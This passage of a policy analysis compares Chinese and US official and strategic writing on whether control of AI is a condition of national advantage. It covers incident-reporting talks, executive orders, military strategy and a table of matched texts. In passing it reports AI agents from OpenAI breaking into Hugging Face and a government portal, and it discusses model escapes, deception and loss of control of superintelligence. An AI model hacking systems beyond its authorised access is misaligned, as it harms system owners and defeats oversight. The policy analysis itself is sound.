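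Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for the arrangement to work, each government must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably appoint technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought anything involving nuclear command should reach the two leaders quickly.

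Triolo's first requirement reveals the most about Chinese policy. Talking to Americans demands little of China, but a duty to report escapes and deceptions would require Chinese companies to tell the state about their failures and the state to decide how to respond. The registration system is only a start, because registration happens before release, and an incident may happen during a test or long after release.

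Thorbecke doubts that the channel would work in a crisis. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. She would also like companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly, because regulators may not keep up with the technology. Triolo was more hopeful that a channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

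Preparations for the second round slowly became more specific. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (VOA, 2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was operating.

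The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added little that the public can check. Xi repeated his appeal for human control and asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. The new American chip restrictions came the same week, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the restrictions as a test of the détente.

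UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November, after the summit, and were still preparing for it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. In a Caixin column, Gilad Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but noted that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the next talks to cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to this, but it would not require anyone to use them.

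Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Neither government then has much reason to accept restraints on its own developers.

### For show, or only near the frontier

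One explanation for the gap between words and conduct is that the language is mainly for show. If so, China would use strong words abroad, make promises that require little of it, and place no new burden on developers as their models improve. The undefined incident channel and the push to match Mythos both fit this explanation. Xi's January remarks to the Politburo about loss of control fit poorly because he made them in private. The mandatory standard for agents also fits poorly, because Chinese companies would have to pay for any real tests in it, and a domestic standard has no foreign audience to impress.

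The other explanation is that Chinese officials mean what they say but think the condition applies only to very advanced systems, which China has only begun to build. Xiaomeng Lu's account of the shift in Xi's language and Eric Xu's argument for catching up first both support this. If this is right, checks will tighten as capability grows, probably first for agents and for models that can carry out cyberattacks, and an accident in a Chinese laboratory would quickly bring new rules. In practice, tighter checks would look like the increased capability testing before release that Schaefer forecasts.

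Z.AI's claim about Mythos is a problem for the frontier explanation. If the claim is true, a Chinese company has reached the frontier in one dangerous field, and some special restriction on its model should already be visible, but none is publicly known. If Z.AI exaggerated, the explanation remains untested. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because the frontier moves and a company a few months behind the Americans can always say it has not reached it. Officials could fix this by naming a level of capability in advance, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with its red line.

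Present evidence somewhat favours the view that China makes control a condition for AI near the frontier over the view that its language about control is for show, mainly because the agent rules impose duties about behaviour that would be unnecessary if the language were for show. But the favoured view is more a forecast of Chinese policy than a description of it. The hardest test would come if a Chinese company wanted to publish the weights of a model that really matched Mythos. If the language is for show, the regulator would ask its usual questions about content and allow the release. If control is a condition near the frontier, authorities in Beijing would either require the company to prove that its safeguards still work once other people have the weights, or block the release.

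## Does US writing state the condition less explicitly?

American officials seem to talk about keeping AI under control less often than Chinese officials do. But two presidential documents connect control with national strength more directly than Xi Jinping has in any published speech, and private American strategists have argued for that connection at length. Donald Trump mostly argues the reverse, that winning the AI race will make a country better able to handle AI's dangers.

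### From "trustworthy" AI to AI "dominance"

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He warned that the United States risked losing ground to strategic competitors unless the government used AI for national security with "responsible speed" and ensured that American AI was safe, secure and trustworthy. He thus made trustworthy AI one of two conditions for staying ahead. "Trustworthy" is broader than "controllable", since Biden's officials also used it to cover privacy and fairness, but a system that ignored its operators could hardly be called trustworthy.

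The memorandum is now mostly of historical interest, although its formal status is unclear. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted. AGORA's entry for Biden's main executive order on AI, the 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, marks that order as "now defunct". The "enacted" label means only that the editors have recorded no revocation, and it does not show that anyone in the Trump administration follows the memorandum.

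Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". Near the start, Trump declares that to maintain its leadership, the country "must" develop AI systems free from ideological bias and engineered social agendas. The sentence has the same structure as Xi's 要……必须…… ("to do this, one must do that") in April 2025. Read literally, it sets a condition for keeping the lead in AI, but the condition concerns what models tell people. It is closer to the Chinese regulator's test questions on "core socialist values" than to stopping a model that disobeys, though the two governments want opposite kinds of answers.

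The administration acted on this in July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan and three more orders. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The other two promote data centres and AI exports. Unlike the neutrality rule, which binds federal buyers, China's content rules apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public.

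The Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. In a passage that Chiang reproduces on a personal website, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology a national security imperative. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, shows that a House subcommittee was still using the plan to prepare legislation in January 2026.

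One short item in the plan does link control with strength. Under a heading on "interpretability, control, and robustness", the plan explains that engineers often cannot tell why a language model gave a particular answer. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan concludes that the United States will be better able to use AI to its fullest potential in national security if researchers solve these problems. It thus connects control of model behaviour to military usefulness and then to national power, the connection missing from Xi's April 2025 remarks.

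"Better able" makes this a claim of degree, since it implies that poorly understood AI is already of some use. The remedy is research, and no product has to wait for the results. Several of the Chinese defence engineers in Bresnick's sample had made nearly the same argument by 2022, so the idea is not particularly American, but in the US case the White House put it in a national strategy.

### Military rules and "imperfect alignment"

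The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement is a looser requirement than control, since a person can judge that a weapon should be launched but have no power over it afterwards. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve many of them before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

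This is a limit on use, though mainly a procedural one. The directive also requires testing to make weapons less likely to attack unintended targets. As with the Chinese definition of "unacceptable" weapons, it mostly requires control that any competent army would want.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with different priorities. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him calling military AI "a race". In a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he writes that "speed wins" and tells commanders to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

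"Alignment" here may not mean what AI researchers mean by it. The sentences just before it are about learning speed and adoption rates, so Hegseth could have been thinking of offices that have not yet agreed on a plan. If he did mean the behaviour of AI systems, he was rejecting the condition of advantage more openly than any Chinese official has in public, by saying that a military gains more from fast, imperfectly controlled AI than from waiting. He was also recommending reasoning that Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, writing in *PLA Daily* in 2020, had predicted governments would follow and had said would result in a prisoner's dilemma.

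He can accept some control as necessary without contradicting himself, because "imperfect" alignment is still alignment. But the deadlines in the strategy all concern speed. The Department of War (2026) requires each of its leading projects to show progress every month and to give future users a first demonstration within six months. Every military department and combatant command had to name at least three follow-on projects within 30 days.

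In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary on the National Defense University's website, Annett and Giordano see the drive to put commercial models such as Grok on Pentagon networks as a change in who holds decision-making authority. Some members of Congress share this concern. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in American forces, but neither has passed. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

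The American account of the Shenzhen understanding with Xi explicitly separates control from advantage. CNBC asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the race. According to Frudd's account, he replied that the question had "two very different" components. One was the race, in which "we must stay ahead". The other was the agreement that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, which had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent presents this simply as a limit on use, since he does not claim that human involvement makes an army stronger. The limit also leaves out operations that are not "major".

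The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons has the same form. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, acknowledges that keeping the nuclear decision in human hands may sound obvious, but he values the understanding as the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries. The United States and China are closest on limits of this sort, perhaps because they can accept them without agreeing on what makes a state powerful.

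### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that Trump used his slogan "whoever wins AI wins" on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei's essay, while conceding that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help address the risks. On 29 September he went further and told executives there would be a winner, a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

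A sympathetic reader could find the condition in the slogan, since a country that had lost control of its AI would not seem to have won anything. Trump's other remarks that month offer little support for this reading. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he dismissed the fear of robots attacking people on 21 September. Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reports that the next day he promised the General Assembly that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in.

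Trump was a little more cautious later in the autumn. At a rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said that superintelligence can sometimes become "too super" and that people have to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" to manage carefully. These remarks treat safety as a secondary aim alongside growth. After the summit, he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", whereas a limit on use applies regardless of cost.

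In his Shenzhen speech, Trump treated "control" as something to prevent. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him opposing anything "to control and stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his new name for AI). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) has "control or stifle", which would mean he opposes control even when it stifles nothing. In both versions he was talking about governments controlling an industry, not people controlling a machine. Xi and Trump could each agree that people should control their machines and still regulate the companies that build them, but in American politics "control" refers to both.

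The new name also makes the subject harder to discuss. Writers on AI safety had reserved "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, which they fear nobody could control. *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion article in Talking Points Memo, argues that the change shifts the question from whether to build such a system to how to win the race to build it. If every chatbot is already "super intelligence", a warning about losing control of superintelligence also sounds like an objection to software that millions of people use without trouble.

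Bessent argued on CNBC that a lead improves safety, saying that any AI attack comes from "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A better model can find a flaw before a rival's model exploits it. But he was wrong that all attacks come from Chinese models. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and a lead over China offers no protection against an American laboratory's agents.

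### The June order and the White House Accord

The administration's 2026 documents emphasize control more than Trump's speeches do. On 2 June he signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order aims to harden government and private computer systems, protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and cultivate advanced AI capabilities. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order focuses on cybersecurity, so it mainly addresses misuse and theft. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic praised it as a step in strengthening America's leadership in AI. That statement links oversight with national strength, but it is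 the company's view, and Anthropic had an interest in pleasing the White House.

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September is the nearest American counterpart to China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Neither is legally binding. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord at length. Each company agrees to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent auditor check that these controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees the arrangement.

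Officials described a similar arrangement for version 3.0 of the Chinese framework, except that the regulator makes the final check. Under the American accord, each company's board makes it, although the signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law. They promise to fix the problems they find but set no level of danger at which a company must stop. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the document is one page long and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among others, attended the meeting without signing.

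The accord's signatories call the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". Like Xi in Shanghai, they present safeguards as necessary for everyone's good and don't mention an advantage over China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Roll Call's transcript *Press Gaggle* (2026), from the same day, a reporter asks Trump who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, and Trump answers that AI is called SI now.

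### Strategists who argue the condition

Private American writers have worked out the connection between control and power in more detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, influenced much of the debate with his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. He does not add that the owner must be able to control it. In another essay, he describes reliable control of systems much smarter than people as an unsolved technical problem that researchers can solve, though failure could end in catastrophe. Readers have to combine the two essays to see that the military advantage depends on control.

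Aschenbrenner does explicitly say that a lead helps with control. He writes that every month of lead "will matter for safety too" and that the risks are greatest in a tight race. A country far ahead can take time to make a system safe without losing first place, which a country barely ahead cannot do. His argument resembles Trump's claim that winning helps with the risks, but for Aschenbrenner the lead is useful because control is necessary and takes time, so a country that never used its lead for safety would have wasted it.

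*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, states in its summary that artificial superintelligence could give an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever "builds and controls" it. "Controls" could mean keeping the system in one's own hands as well as making it obey, so what looks like the clearest American statement of the condition is ambiguous. The next sentences are about espionage and claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The report is therefore at least partly talking about possession, much as Chinese writers are when they call for autonomously controllable technology, although the Chinese concern is that foreigners will cut off supply and the report's is that they will steal the technology.

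The most complete argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if a state racing to build superintelligence loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including the state itself. If the state does control the system, it can threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

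In this argument, superintelligence is an advantage or a disaster for its owner depending on whether the owner can control the model's behaviour, so control is a condition of advantage in the full sense. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that control is not enough, because a state that looked likely to achieve it would give its rivals more reason to attack. The blogger thezvi explains why in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Strong AI could produce drone swarms, cyber weapons or something nobody has thought of, and could upset nuclear deterrence. A country about to fall behind might conclude that it must act at once, even by going to war.

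The argument is weakest for systems that a state controls most of the time. Its two outcomes are extremes, and if Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment is about AI, he is betting that in many cases between them AI brings power despite its faults. He is probably right about today's systems. The Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI but didn't deprive the United States of its lead. The condition becomes harder to avoid as systems become capable enough that a single loss of control could not be undone.

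Wang has since become more pessimistic. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives people more autonomy. If he is right, the controlled superintelligence that worries rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy* may be impossible, and no country could gain the advantage. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence.

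Some American AI developers conclude instead that AI development should slow down. In July 2026 senior figures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement on the pace of frontier AI development, reproduced by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI. They see a real risk that AI will improve faster than "our ability to understand or control" it, and they write that realising AI's potential may require the option to buy time. The statement concerns AI's benefit to humanity, as do most of the Chinese texts that make safeguards a necessary condition. Opening with a claim about American advantage would have fit poorly with the signatories' request that Washington support an international effort.

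Amodei's essay of September 2026 returns to the national interest by pairing a slowdown with continued curbs on chip exports to China. The curbs would preserve the US lead so that China could not overtake during the slowdown, and the slowdown would keep the leading country from having systems it could not be sure of. He goes further than Aschenbrenner by asking companies to use their lead now to slow down. Eric Xu of Huawei wanted Chinese developers to speed up until they could see the risks, whereas Amodei thinks American developers have already seen enough risk to slow down.

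Other commentators doubt that the two goals conflict much in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety work on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might help the country that does it. But this claim is about present safety work, and a long pause of the kind Amodei's critics fear would set a country back more.

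American leaders may also leave the condition out because they take control for granted. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation compares the belief that superintelligence "is easily controlled and that China desires it" with the domino theory, the mistaken idea that led America into Vietnam. The author thinks neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence. If so, that would explain why neither Trump nor Xi has said how a country would have to control it.

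### Published counts

The published word counts discussed so far cannot settle the comparison. Guo and Zhang's study comes closest because it covers both countries, but it records only which words appear near "safety" and *anquan*. A sentence that makes safety a condition of national power would therefore score the same as one that lists the two side by side. The study's texts also end before Xi's 2026 speeches and the White House Accord.

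Lim's count of articles that leave the final decision with a commander is more relevant to this question in one respect. But he does not compare it with an American newspaper, so it is unclear whether his figures are high or low for a military publication.

Answering the question with a count would require human coders to draw texts of equal rank from both countries, read them in the original language, and mark every sentence that makes control a condition of something, recording what is controlled and what benefit depends on it. Two coders would have to work separately and compare results, because phrases such as "initiative in governance" or "builds and controls" can reasonably go in more than one category. They would also have to report how many texts contain no such sentence, which is probably most.

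### Matched pairs

A few matched texts cannot replace such a count, but they show where the wording differs. The table classifies each text by the four kinds of claim used throughout and by what is supposed to be under control. It uses the Xinhua summary of Xi's April 2025 remarks.

| Kind of text | Chinese text | US text |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's instructions at home | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025. Condition of advantage (breakthroughs) and ownership condition; control of models is a parallel aim | Trump's order, January 2025. Condition of advantage in form, but about ideological content; no claim about models that disobey |
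| Leader's speech to foreign governments | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026. Parallel aim, close to a limit on use; control of AI systems | Trump in Shenzhen, November 2026. Parallel aim, with safety second; "control" means regulation |
| National plan | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, 2025. Parallel aim; governance of AI in general | AI Action Plan, 2025. Condition of advantage, as a matter of degree; control of model behaviour |
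| Voluntary safety document | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026. Parallel aim; model behaviour, supply, and information | White House Accord, 2026. Parallel aim; model behaviour and misuse |
| Rules on weapons | Papers for the UN, 2021 and 2022. Limit on use; weapons | Directive 3000.09, 2023 revision. Limit on use, mostly procedural; weapons |
| Military writing on speed | Rong and Hu in *PLA Daily*, 2025. Limit on use, even at some cost to deterrence; weapons and AGI | Hegseth's strategy, 2026. None of the four; speed matters more than perfect alignment |
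| Strategist's essay | Zhou Li, 2026. Parallel aim; what he calls a prerequisite is electricity | *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025. Condition of advantage; control of model behaviour |
| Company head | Eric Xu, September 2026. Parallel aim, with catching up first; model behaviour | Amodei, September 2026. Parallel aims that need each other; model behaviour |

Two of the eight American texts, the Action Plan and *Superintelligence Strategy*, make control of model behaviour a condition of national advantage, and none of the Chinese texts does. But the Chinese texts are more uniform. Six of the eight Chinese authors treat control of AI systems as a parallel aim, and the other two as a limit on use. The American texts range from making control a full condition to Hegseth's apparent rejection of such a condition.

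The pairs of military texts are the least well matched. Hegseth's strategy is an order to his department, while Rong and Hu's piece is a newspaper essay. The PLA presumably has its own orders on AI, but it doesn't publish them, so American orders can only be compared with what Chinese officers are allowed to publish.

### What skews the comparison

The American texts have an advantage in this comparison because they are longer. A Politburo summary gives each point a sentence or two, which is too little room to argue why control matters for power, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* is a long paper written to persuade. Length matters less in comparing the leaders, because the full texts of Xi's three speeches of 2026 are long enough to contain such an argument and do not. Trump's version is usually a four-word slogan, and a fair reader should not code it as though he had drafted it with care.

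Counting uses of "control" would also be misleading in both languages. A search for *kekong* would pick up every mention of autonomously controllable chips. In English, a search for "control" would pick up mentions of export controls, arms control, Trump's objections to regulation and the accord's "internal controls", a term from auditing. Both counts would be too high, by different amounts. Translation adds errors too, such as the extra "musts" in the English versions of Xi's April 2025 summary.

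The strategists in the table are not typical either. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are well known for arguing that AI power depends on control, as Zeng Yi is in China for putting safety first. Replacing Zhou Li with Zeng would compare an American argument about national power with a Chinese argument about human survival, and Zeng argues for control just as explicitly. Most American strategists also write without mentioning control. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, about the sale of Nvidia chips to China, describes a dispute that depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive.

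Americans can also publish arguments that embarrass their own government, and often do. Chinese scholars conduct much of their policy debate through internal channels. A Chinese equivalent of *Superintelligence Strategy* may exist without outsiders having seen it, so its absence from the public record is weak evidence that nobody in Beijing has made the argument.

Changes of administration affect only the American side. In December 2024 the main American strategy was Biden's memorandum, which made trustworthy AI a condition of keeping up with competitors. A month later the policy was dominance. By June 2026 Trump was asking to see advanced models before release, which Fortune treated as a reversal, and by late September he had signed a document about alignment. A claim about "the American position" therefore needs a date. Xi has used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" since 2018,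 through several generations of the technology.

### More mentions, fuller arguments

These findings would be consistent if Chinese official texts mention control more often but American strategists argue the condition more fully. The claim about strategists is well supported. Among Chinese writers, Rong and Hu come nearest to the same question, but they defend control on moral and political grounds. The scientists who signed the Venice statement left readers to infer the condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers both whether the state that builds the system keeps control of it and whether it loses control, and describes how rivals would respond in each case.

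It is plausible but unproven that US officials mention the condition less often than Chinese officials do. Xi, his ministries and the standards committee all repeat "controllable" or "under human control", and Trump has no equivalent phrase. But Chinese officials repeat the leadership's phrases to show loyalty, so a higher count would partly reflect discipline. American officials have no duty to repeat Trump's wording, and the Action Plan includes a technical argument about interpretability that he has never made.

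The pattern is also inconsistent within each government. The one passage in which American officials tie control of models to national power is a minor item in the Action Plan, which is about winning the AI race, and six months later Hegseth told his commanders to accept imperfect alignment. The passage is about whether armed forces can rely on AI, so the military strategy would have been the natural place to apply its reasoning if the administration had adopted it as policy.
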